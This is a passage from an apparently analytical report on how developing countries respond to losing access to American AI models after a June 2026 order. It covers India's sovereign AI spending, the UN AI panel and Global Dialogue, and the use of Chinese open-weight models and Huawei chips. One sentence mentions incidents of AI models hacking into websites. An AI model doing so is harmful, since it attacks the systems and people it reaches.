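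Most Indian users lost little in practice, since they went back for 19 days to models they had been using a week earlier. They worried more about the precedent. India had joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, in February, but the order four months later made no exception for it or any ally. Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* notes that the order treated a bank in Mumbai, a hospital in Nairobi and a university in Berlin alike.

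### The argument over sovereign AI

India was Anthropic's second-largest market. One day before the order, the IT company Tata Consultancy Services had announced plans to train 50,000 employees on Claude. Mohandas Pai, an investor and former finance chief of the IT company Infosys, called for a sovereign AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and 2 trillion rupees ($21 billion) in credit guarantees for chips and data centres. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted Indian firms to use smaller, open models, including Chinese ones.

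The government's existing programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years, or about 21 billion rupees a year if spread evenly. Pai was asking for some 24 times that annual amount. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that his fund would quadruple annual spending, but this compares his yearly figure with the Mission's five-year total.

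Others doubted that India needed its own frontier model. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Consultancy Services, have argued that India would gain more from applications than from competing to build the largest models, according to Outlook Business. *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) adds that India lacks the computing power and chip industry to compete, and argues that its strength is a market no AI company can ignore. People in both camps had a financial interest, since Chandrasekaran's company earns money by adapting foreign models and investors like Pai could gain from public funds.

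The case for applications has an obvious weakness after June, because an application stops working if somebody withdraws the model behind it. Its defenders can answer that developers can switch models, and that June's order left many available. Mint takes a middle position, arguing that India needs no equivalent of Claude, only assurance that the AI tools its government depends on run on Indian soil and that no foreign directive can disable them. This is the cheapest proposal, and a modest model would probably be enough for work such as checking tax returns. The proposal is less convincing for cybersecurity, where Indian payment companies had wanted Mythos itself.

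Some Indian experts wanted better terms from Washington instead. One lawyer asked for "allied-tier treatment", or at least clear rules for trusted partners, so that access would not depend on case-by-case favours.

### What India had funded and built by late 2026

The government began working on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure soon after the order, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Besides testing software with substitutes for Mythos, the IT ministry was promoting open-weight models that can run without sending data abroad by October, Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* reports. India could take these steps immediately and at low cost.

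Pai's fund had no legislation behind it in June, and official figures in the autumn still showed the Mission's original budget. The Mission had not been able to spend even that. According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, it spent 192.5 million rupees in its first financial year. The government cut the second year's allocation from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion and allotted 10 billion for the third, which ends in March 2027. If the Mission spends both allocations in full, it will have used about 18% of its budget after three of its five years.

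Its chips also predate the order. The Mission had more than 38,000 AI processors available to Indian users in December 2025 and more than 45,000 by June 2026, all imported, and its head had said the number could reach 100,000 by the end of the year. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026) reports that by August the Mission had approved 237 projects for cheap computing time, totalling 9.3 million processor-hours. Running day and night, 45,000 processors would supply that in about nine days. This lends some support to a report, cited by Financial Express, that nearly 80% of the processors sit unused.

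India therefore seems to be short of both computing power and customers for it. Customers are scarce because large Indian IT companies prefer global cloud services, few start-ups train their own models, and most AI products that Indians use are foreign, according to an October study by the research firm Rhodium Group. Indian AI start-ups raised $1.3 billion in 2025, 0.6% of private AI investment worldwide.

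The Mission produced several models. In the autumn the government unveiled EKA-1, a model with 26 billion parameters for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and two smaller ones called Dhīr. Sarvam, a Bengaluru company, had released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February, before the order. The government had also chosen the companies for its model programme before the order. None of these models is nearly as capable as Fable 5. ZenteiQ trained the Dhīr models on Google's chips in Google's cloud, so an American company supplied the computing power for part of India's sovereign AI.

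The largest sum came from a different programme, Semicon 2.0, a chip-making plan worth 1.27 trillion rupees (about $13 billion) that the cabinet approved on 15 July, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). The government's stated reasons were growth, secure supply chains and technological leadership. Semicon 2.0 followed an earlier plan worth 760 billion rupees and is too large to have been designed in a month, so the June order can at most have helped it win approval.

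### How long a substitute takes, and who could copy India

India built the PARAM supercomputer in three years because it could buy the parts. C-DAC imported the processors, later including Intel's, and American controls did not stop it from linking hundreds of them together. India could not buy the knowledge of how to build a cryogenic engine once Russia withdrew, so ISRO had to learn it by trial and failure. AI models are more like PARAM, because their designs are widely published and a competent team with enough chips can train a respectable one in months. The United States can still restrict the chips directly, though its November 2026 rule left India off the licence list.

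The other difference is that the AI frontier keeps moving. A monsoon forecaster in 1991 could work well with a machine that matched a Cray designed in the early 1980s, and a rocket engine from 2014 lifts satellites as well as an older one. A bank defending itself against attackers with the newest models gets much less from one that is two years behind. The Indian Express' *If India wants to play 'landlord' in AI ecosystem* puts the projected 2026 cost of training and running models at $45.8 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. The IndiaAI Mission's allocation for the year is roughly $105 million. The newspaper warns that a public programme and a company are not directly comparable, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

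India also had advantages that took decades to build. Several of its laboratories were already working on parallel computers when the Cray dispute began, and by the end of 1992 C-DAC employed 200 scientists and engineers. The government was willing to fund ISRO's rocket engine through twenty years of setbacks. In both older cases, India could also get part of what it wanted from abroad in the meantime.

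These cases are poor evidence that being denied technology drives countries out of an arrangement. India went back to buying American supercomputers, joined the missile control regime that had blocked it from getting rocket engine technology, and in 2026 kept negotiating for Mythos until its cybersecurity agency got access. Building its own supercomputers and rocket engines put India in a better position as a customer and partner, and it gave up little to do so. Its PARAM supercomputer cost 370 million rupees, when an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million.

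A state such as Rwanda could not do the same. At the $25,000 a chip that CSIS assumed for Nvidia's H100, a pool of 45,000 would cost about $1.1 billion, or some 8% of Rwanda's annual economic output, excluding buildings and electricity. A small state also lacks the bargaining power that Yadav sees in India's market, because losing its customers would barely affect an AI company. Brazil and Indonesia have larger economies and could afford a national pool of chips, but under the November rule their own companies need an American licence to import them. For a ministry in Senegal or Kenya, the realistic substitute is an open-weight model that somebody else has trained. It could keep running on a few local servers during an order like June's, though it would be weaker than Fable 5.

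## The United Nations forums: a seat for every state

Few developing countries could build their own supercomputer or rocket engine as India did, but nearly all have a seat at the United Nations. Since 2025 the UN has had two AI bodies, a panel of 40 experts who review the science and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Any member state can nominate people for the panel and speak at the Dialogue, but neither body can make rules.

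### From the Global Digital Compact to two bodies

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding framework for cooperation on internet access, data, cybersecurity and AI. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted it by consensus in September 2024. Governments agreed in the compact to set up the panel and the Dialogue, and eleven months later the Assembly adopted the detailed terms without a vote.

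Those terms, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), exclude military AI, so governments that want to discuss it still have to do so elsewhere. The UN AI Advisory Body had identified the use of AI in war as a subject that regions care about but the major initiatives neglect.

The Secretary-General runs an open call for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and recommends 40 people based on expertise, region and gender. The General Assembly then appoints them for three years. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first panel, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first two are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

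No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Americans and Chinese together can therefore fill at most four of the 40 seats, although their countries have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. But members serve as individuals, so a Kenyan member would not represent Kenya.

The panel publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. The Assembly required the reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", much like those of the UN's climate panel. Tanner and colleagues report that Bengio and Ressa defended this limit when they presented the first report in July 2026, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. The limit probably matters most to ministries without AI specialists, which get a survey of the risks but no advice on which to tackle first.

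The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alongside another UN conference. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, again one from each group of countries, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The Assembly scheduled only two sessions, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. When it reviews the Compact in September 2027, it may decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue. The panel's members serve three-year terms, so their terms could outlast the Dialogue, where the panel presents its reports.

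### Geneva, 6 and 7 July 2026

Every member state could attend the first session, but at least 30 of the 193 sent no delegation. The co-chairs' summary reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues, by contrast, describe all 193 states at the same table. Far more states took part than had attended any of the AI summits.

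The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. For the EU, Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for developing countries to have guaranteed access to AI.

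Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, argued that the next divide "will increasingly be about access to the capacity to shape technology" (quoted in Schoemaker, 2026, *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*). The co-chairs took up this point in their summary, which calls for investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions to build developing countries' ability to develop, shape and govern AI.

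The bloc's members do not agree on everything. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compared the written statements and found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in those of the G77, Türkiye and Japan. The EU and Australia referred to international human rights law, as did Uruguay in its own statement. Uruguay thus read out a bloc position that omitted a principle it supports, and the division did not separate rich countries from poor ones. The article concluded that universal access to AI, along with the capacity to govern it, was the only recurring theme that could produce commitments.

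### What the wider membership did to the agenda

In the submissions before Geneva, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. But the form, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its reply, let respondents choose up to four priorities from a list of themes, so a government could choose both. The ranking is presumably based on how often each theme was chosen. ITU's announcement also doesn't include the number of submissions from governments.

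The official agenda is better evidence. At Bletchley the main subjects were misuse of frontier models and loss of control over them. Geneva had four main themes:

- the opportunities and wider effects of AI
- the divide between countries that have AI and those that lack it
- safe and trustworthy systems
- human rights and human oversight.

The change began before anyone wrote a submission. Developing countries are a majority in the General Assembly, and states that had no part in drafting the Bletchley agenda helped to write the Dialogue's. The 2025 terms made closing digital divides one of the Dialogue's purposes and listed help with high-performance computing among its topics.

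Safety stayed on the agenda as membership widened. The New Delhi declaration had dropped frontier risk, but Geneva kept a theme for safety. In a later discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants thought the panel's report had taken the UN debate beyond capacity-building and into safety and security. This counts against the fear that including more countries must weaken the focus on safety. However, it is easy to keep every subject on the agenda when nobody has to agree on a text, and the co-chairs recorded that governments still differed over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

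The two priorities also depend on each other. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) argues that safety rules cannot work without trained regulators, judges, auditors and procurement officials. Regulators cannot enforce limits on a frontier model they cannot evaluate. The paper adds that policymakers in Asia and the Pacific have hardly begun to discuss catastrophic risk because they are busy trying to keep up with foreign technology.

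Late in 2026 the UN and Barbados called a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with one roundtable on managing risks and another on access and languages. The organisers did not plan to negotiate formal rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, explained the choice of host in an interview with Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI*. He said the countries most exposed to global problems should help shape decisions about them. He also said that AI risks arise wherever people deploy a system without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only in a few American and Chinese laboratories.

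### The September debates in New York

AI was a major subject at the General Assembly's meeting of world leaders in September 2026. The Security Council also held a session on AI, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to cooperate. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Council that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She said they should not simply receive standards that they had played too little part in creating. The Democratic Republic of Congo gained official access to Claude the same month.

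Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI that year, compared with five delegations four years earlier. He asked who designs the technology, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of both speeches, reports that President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax".

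Gill gave Goldberg different figures, counting 135 countries that mentioned AI in their speeches, up from nearly 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Neither man explained his method, but by either count about two-thirds or more of the UN's members mentioned it.

The increase does not measure resentment at being left out, because the totals include rich countries worried about AI hacking as well as poor countries asking for chips. Gill traced the new concern to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites, and Finland and Norway used the week to call for control of frontier AI. Wagner's and Rahman's speeches are better evidence of the grievance than the totals.

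### Voice without authority

Developing countries have gained a voice but still have no vote on anything that binds a chip exporter or a frontier developer. The panel cannot make recommendations, and the Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Less than two months after the September speeches, the US Bureau of Industry and Security required licences for chip sales to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, none of which had a say in the decision.

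Campaigners from developing countries had criticised this weakness before Geneva. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) argues that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" and that the many summits have failed to address the power of a few corporations. The two groups want to apply the climate agreements' principle that all states share responsibility but richer ones carry more of it. Bot Populi's essay *AI regulation talk*, published the same year, calls for a binding global agreement.

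The Security Council can impose obligations on every state, and the Democratic Republic of Congo holds one of its elected seats. But the United States and China are permanent members, and each can veto any resolution that would restrict its own companies.

When Balasyan (2026), in *Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе*, pointed out that the Compact places no obligations on states, Gill replied that much of the necessary law already exists. He said that human rights law, the laws of war and environmental agreements bind governments, and that the task is to connect them to AI. That may help a citizen whom an automated system has treated unfairly, but it does little for a government that wants chips, because none of those laws gives it a right to buy them.

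Defenders of the UN can also point to talks that later produced binding rules. In 1963 the General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space, and four years later the Outer Space Treaty turned most of them into law. In 2019 a majority voted, over American and European objections, to begin work on a treaty against cybercrime. Governments signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, and VietnamPlus' *Vietnam, UN step up cooperation on information, communications, digital governance* cites the signing as a Vietnamese contribution to cooperation.

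The United States and the Soviet Union, then the leading space powers, both wanted a space treaty, but the United States did not sign the cybercrime convention in Hanoi. Developing countries can therefore use their majority to get a treaty written, but they cannot make the states with the technology join it. The US government's present attitude to AI makes the cybercrime convention the closer parallel, although the US has opened separate talks with China. The convention took six years, so at the same pace an AI treaty begun in 2027 would open for signature in 2033.

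Influence without binding rules is more likely in the near term. Schoemaker, who works at the United Nations University's policy research centre, notes that governments already let other states review their human rights records and the IMF review their economies. He argues that these reviews have changed how states behave, and proposes something similar for digital policy. The IMF comparison probably overstates what reviews alone can do, since the IMF also lends money to many of the countries it reviews.

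### The 2027 review

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). They have a harder job than their predecessors from El Salvador and Estonia. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the Assembly asked them to hold talks among governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the review of the Compact that September.

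Governments could limit that review to progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, or they could extend it to all the other arrangements that affect them, including the network of safety institutes, the G7's code and the newer Chinese and American groupings. Schoemaker wants the broader review because each of those groups chooses its own members and gives outsiders no standing. He argues that a state with nothing to trade can only wait for them to provide computing power and standards on their terms. In his view, this is why the states with the least leverage defend the UN most strongly.

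A broad review would be harder to finish. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) makes the general point that including everyone gives the process its legitimacy but makes substantive agreement difficult. By Buchanan and Keohane's standards, the UN forums do well on openness, but by the end of 2026 they had delivered little that developing countries could use.

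### What developing countries asked for and what they got

The most concrete request is for a Global Fund on AI to help pay for infrastructure. South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, made it in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). South Centre also asked for mandatory technology transfer, with training, and for developing countries to control how others use their national data. The Global South Alliance's earlier *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) supported building on the fund and asked for a way to track what donors pay.

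The UN AI Advisory Body recommended such a fund in 2024. The current proposal is for $3 billion. In September 2026 Schoemaker still described the fund as proposed, and no government or company appears to have paid into it by then. The UN also has a network for building AI skills, with centres nominated in more than 20 countries, but nominated centres do not necessarily have budgets.

The Assembly gave the two new bodies no extra money either. It told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate towards the travel costs of people from developing countries. Companies have also set up programmes, such as OpenAI's $50 million fund for non-profits, but the donors decide who benefits.

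The requested sum is modest next to what the industry spends. It is less than half of what the hardware for xAI's Colossus cost by March 2025. Divided equally among the G77's 134 members, it would come to about $22 million each:

$3,000 million ÷ 134 ≈ $22.4 million

$22.4 million ÷ $25,000 a chip ≈ 900 chips

Nine hundred chips are far too few to train a frontier model, and buying them would leave no money for buildings, electricity or staff. But sharing them could greatly help a small country's universities.

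The cheapest request is for help taking part in the forums. Schoemaker wants support for governments that cannot afford to send a delegation, and for ministries that lack the expertise to follow a technical negotiation or form a position. A few million dollars a year would probably pay for flights and technical advisers for the poorest states, but the Assembly has left even travel costs to voluntary donors.

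## Chinese models and chips as an alternative supply

While the UN fund for computing power was still a proposal, anyone with a good internet connection could already download a strong Chinese model for free. Chinese chips are much harder to get, because Huawei, the main supplier, cannot make enough for its customers in China. Developing countries can therefore replace American models far more easily than American chips.

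### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

The developer of a closed model keeps its trained parameters, or weights, on its own servers, and customers send their questions there. The American order of June 2026 worked because Anthropic could stop answering them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and a downloaded copy runs without any connection to the developer (Osaji, 2026, *China Is Running a Different AI Race*). Washington could order an American website to delete the weights, but it could not delete the copies on servers in Kampala or Jakarta.

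The abandoned 2025 chip rule did not cover published weights, and CSIS warned that it therefore gave middle-tier countries a reason to turn to open-weight models.

The supply of updates is less secure, because a Chinese company can stop publishing new versions at any time. Users would then have to fix the faults of an ageing model themselves, which DeepSeek's licence allows. But people who use DeepSeek's website instead of downloading the model depend on the company's servers, and DeepSeek could cut them off as easily as Anthropic cut off the users of Fable 5.

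Downloading a large model is also of little use without the chips to run it. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026) puts DeepSeek V4 at 1.6 trillion parameters, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts it at no more than 1 trillion. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 8 to 12 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Google's open-weight Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, would fit on one. A ministry could afford twelve chips, which would cost at least $300,000, but it would need many more to serve a whole civil service.

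### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

By the summer of 2026, the gap between the best Chinese and American models was small. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and released the weights 11 days later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites independent measures that place Kimi K3 within one generation of American frontier models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that in August it was third on the Vals Index, which ranks models by test scores, behind two Claude models.

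Another common figure, from Stanford University's AI Index, is that the leading Chinese model was 2.7% behind the leading American one by March 2026, according to Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America*. The figure compares Chinese and American models, not open and closed ones, and a difference in test scores does not convert directly into months of delay.

These comparisons probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are now, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after all of the comparisons were made. They also cover general ability, while the largest gap may be in cybersecurity, where American developers reserve their strongest functions for approved users. For ordinary office work, a small gap may not matter. In The Washington Post's *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices*, a salesperson at a Chinese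 AI company said that offering "80 percent of the value" at a much lower price would be enough to win customers.

### How widely people use Chinese models

Nobody counts every model in use, so researchers rely on partial measures. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, tracked visits to chatbot websites. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated use from data that the company's own products collect. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, publishes each company's share of the traffic. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports how those shares changed in early 2026. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, records downloads and "derivatives", the adapted versions that users upload. *China and the United States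 Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) gives recent counts of these.

| Measure | What it counts | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Visits to 20 chatbot providers' sites from 135 countries | Chinese share: 3% in late 2024, 13% in February 2025, about 6% in August 2025 | Phone apps, software that calls a model directly, downloaded models |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's usage data, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population | DeepSeek use in Africa two to four times that in other regions, late 2025 | Downloaded models, other Chinese chatbots |
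| OpenRouter | Text that developers send through one service | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together fell from 55% to 33%, January to June 2026 | Customers who buy directly from a developer |
| Hugging Face | Derivatives of each company's models | Over 150,000 for Alibaba's Qwen, 83,000 for Google, 2026 | Where users are, and whether they use the model |

The two measures that give results by country cover chatbots on the developers' servers, so the best regional evidence leaves out downloaded models, which an export order cannot affect. OpenRouter's traffic comes mostly from rich countries. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports a 2025 study in which the United States, Singapore and Germany were the three largest sources of traffic, ahead of China.

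The evidence of adoption is strongest in Africa. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's popularity there to its free chatbot, which requires no credit card, and to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei through telecom services. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and its adjustments to the usage data probably matter most in Africa, where many people go online only by phone. Generative AI use is also low. In early 2026, 23.1% of working-age people in South Africa, 14.8% in Egypt and 10.1% in Nigeria had used it, according to iAfrica, which relied on Microsoft's data.

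African developers also build on Chinese models. AfriqueQwen-14B, for example, is a version of Qwen trained in 20 African languages, according to Zee News' *China's AI strategy is reshaping the developing world*.

The evidence from South-East Asia comes mostly from interviews. The Wire China found billboards for Huawei's and Alibaba's AI in Jakarta's main airport. Tze Jin Shee of Entermind AI, a Malaysian consultancy, told the magazine that his firm wanted the largest model available and that no Western developer offered an open model that large. Singapore, a rich country, built its national Sea-Lion model on Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

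RAND found some of the smallest gains in 2025 in South Asia and some of the largest in several South American countries, but more recent figures for Latin America are hard to find. In *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, a director at the Latin American Council of Social Sciences said that countries in the region had begun using Chinese tools to deal with climate change and improve production, but the report included no figures.

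In August 2025, Chinese chatbots were still used far less than American ones in all but a few countries. American providers received about 93% of visits, and the Chinese share had halved since DeepSeek's first burst of publicity. These figures are a year old and predate Kimi K3.

### Huawei's attempts to sell AI chips abroad

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement within days without explaining why, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. The US government had just warned companies worldwide that using the Ascend 910C could break American export law, arguing that Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or make the chips.

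Sixteen months later, Malaysia was considering the same chip again. *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, cites unnamed people who said the government was leaning towards the 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). The government wanted greater control over national data. The purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI processors over American ones. Wang (2026) reports in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that no supplier had won the contract by 8 September.

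Huawei was also bidding to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, and American officials were preparing a rival bid. Neither deal is a documented sale. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company supplied limited quantities of chips to "some countries where demand is particularly strong", without naming them. He also said that Huawei had no plan to expand fully abroad because it could not meet demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

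Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware expected this to fall short of demand. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures them, gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of a related model, the 950DT, in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, which suggests strong demand.

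Chinese companies still want American chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Washington approved shipping nearly 900,000 advanced American AI chips to them, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. That is more than Huawei's target for the whole year, although some approved chips may never have arrived. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

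### How much of one project Huawei could supply

Malaysia's national project is small enough for Huawei to supply in full. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026. Dividing this by the 750,000 chips it planned to make gives a rough price:

$12 billion ÷ 750,000 ≈ $16,000 a chip

$494 million ÷ $16,000 ≈ 31,000 chips

This is about 4% of the year's target. The estimate is crude because the revenue includes other processors, the 910C is an older chip than the 950PR, and Malaysia would have to spend part of the money on buildings and power.

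A large commercial data centre is a different matter. The 950PR can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as Nvidia's H100. In total processing performance (TPP), the whole year's target comes to:

1,000 × 8 = 8,000 TPP a chip

750,000 × 8,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 379,000 H100 equivalents

CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, enough to power about 419,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts a chip. Huawei's entire annual output would provide about 90% of that computing power, and exporting a tenth of its output would provide about 9%. A one-gigawatt site in the Gulf would hold about 667,000 H100s, and the same exports would provide less than 6% of its computing power. The real shares would be lower, because operators now fill such sites with newer Nvidia chips that do more work for each unit of power.

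Huawei could therefore equip a few government projects that Beijing cares about, but it could not replace Nvidia across Malaysia's or the Gulf's data-centre industry. Its chips would also use more electricity for the same work. Chips planned for 2027 will be roughly twice as fast as the current ones, so this estimate may not hold for long.

### Price, availability, language or resentment

Users might choose a Chinese model because it is cheaper, because they cannot get an American one, because it works better in their language, or because they resent American policy. Comparing users who differ in only some of these respects helps tell the reasons apart.

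Chinese models are also gaining popularity in the United States, where people have no grievance about being shut out by their own government. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, attribute this to the models' affordability and efficiency. Christian Guntur Lebang, of the Jakarta think tank Lab45, told The Wire China that Indonesian developers consider Claude the better model but "will always pick the cheapest one". In July 2025 DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $8 for its comparable model.

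RAND's researchers nevertheless concluded that price did not explain the pattern they saw, because about 98% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. That conclusion applies to people chatting on a website, but not to developers, who pay for every token and are mostly missing from RAND's data. Even among chatbot users, Chinese models gained more in poorer countries, although the correlation with income per head was weak (−0.25), with income accounting for about 6% of the variation between countries.

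The availability of alternatives clearly affects DeepSeek's adoption at the extremes. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, where American companies restrict their services or sanctions apply. Its share was minimal in Israel and South Korea, where people already had chatbots that suited them. For a Malaysian firm that wants to run a very large model on its own servers, a Chinese model may be the only choice.

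Better language support increases the use of AI, but it does not consistently favour China. Generative AI use in South Korea rose from about 26% to over 30% of working-age people in the second half of 2025. Microsoft attributes this partly to OpenAI's progress in Korean. Its models' score on the country's university entrance exam rose from 16 with GPT-3.5 to 100 with GPT-5. In Uganda, Sunflower's developers built their model for local languages on Qwen 3 but used Google's Gemma for newer work. Training costs were about the same, but Gemma needed less computing power, could run on a phone and could learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. Munga concludes that African developers are choosing Chinese models for what they offer, not because they come from China.

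The June 2026 order is the best test of whether resentment drives the use of Chinese models, but the timing suggests that resentment isn't the main cause. UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI* reports that Chinese models' share on leading services like OpenRouter rose from 10% in January to 36% by late April. They held six of OpenRouter's top ten places in March, according to The Manila Times' *LLMs continue to drive global AI development* (2026), and Kimi K2.6 led the ranking in May. Most of the fall in American companies' share therefore probably came before the order. Nobody seems to have published figures by country for the months after the order, so its effect on use in developing countries remains unknown.

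The order may have mattered more to governments. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that the order made many governments more anxious to secure their own supply and more interested in open-weight models. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes Chinese officials pitching such models to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and other countries at a UN conference in Geneva weeks later. Before the order, in January 2026, the Mail & Guardian opinion article *The Global South's new AI architects* had already argued that a service another country could switch off through its export laws was no basis for national infrastructure.

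Fear of losing a service and resentment are different motives for seeking alternatives to American models. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for Americans too, and entrepreneurs told Dawn that the episode had made them want several suppliers. A resentful government would avoid American models even when it could rely on them. India acted more like a cautious government, which would keep using American models and hold an open-weight model in reserve. It kept asking for Mythos while it promoted open-weight models.

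Malaysia's Huawei project could become the clearest case of a government giving something up to use Chinese chips, since the Ascend 910C is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips and choosing it would defy Washington. But a person familiar with the government's thinking told Bloomberg that it sees the decision as purely commercial. The American licence rule of November also makes a purchase harder to interpret, because Malaysia might now choose Huawei only to avoid waiting for a licence.

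### Fewer open releases from China

The supply of free models depends on companies that earn little from them directly. Sharma describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling services around them. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, some of these business models may not last, and the Chinese government's support is not guaranteed to continue.

The Wire China reported in June 2026 that Alibaba had stopped releasing the weights of its latest Qwen models. Qwen has more derivatives on Hugging Face than any other model family. People who built on earlier versions can keep them but cannot download the newest. Other companies have not followed Alibaba, and Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3, its strongest model, the next month.

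Chinese officials are giving mixed signals about open models. President Xi Jinping has encouraged them without attaching conditions. But Homeland Security News Wire reports that the planning ministry has tied sharing to compliance systems and that China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how companies release models. Such rules would give Beijing a way to reduce the number of releases, though they would not necessarily do so. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that China would not want models as capable as Mythos to be open either, if it considered them risky.

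American chip rules could also slow the next generation of free Chinese models that developers in Africa and Asia build on. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips. The November 2026 rule limits how much computing power they can rent abroad.

### Safety rules that depend on controlling supply

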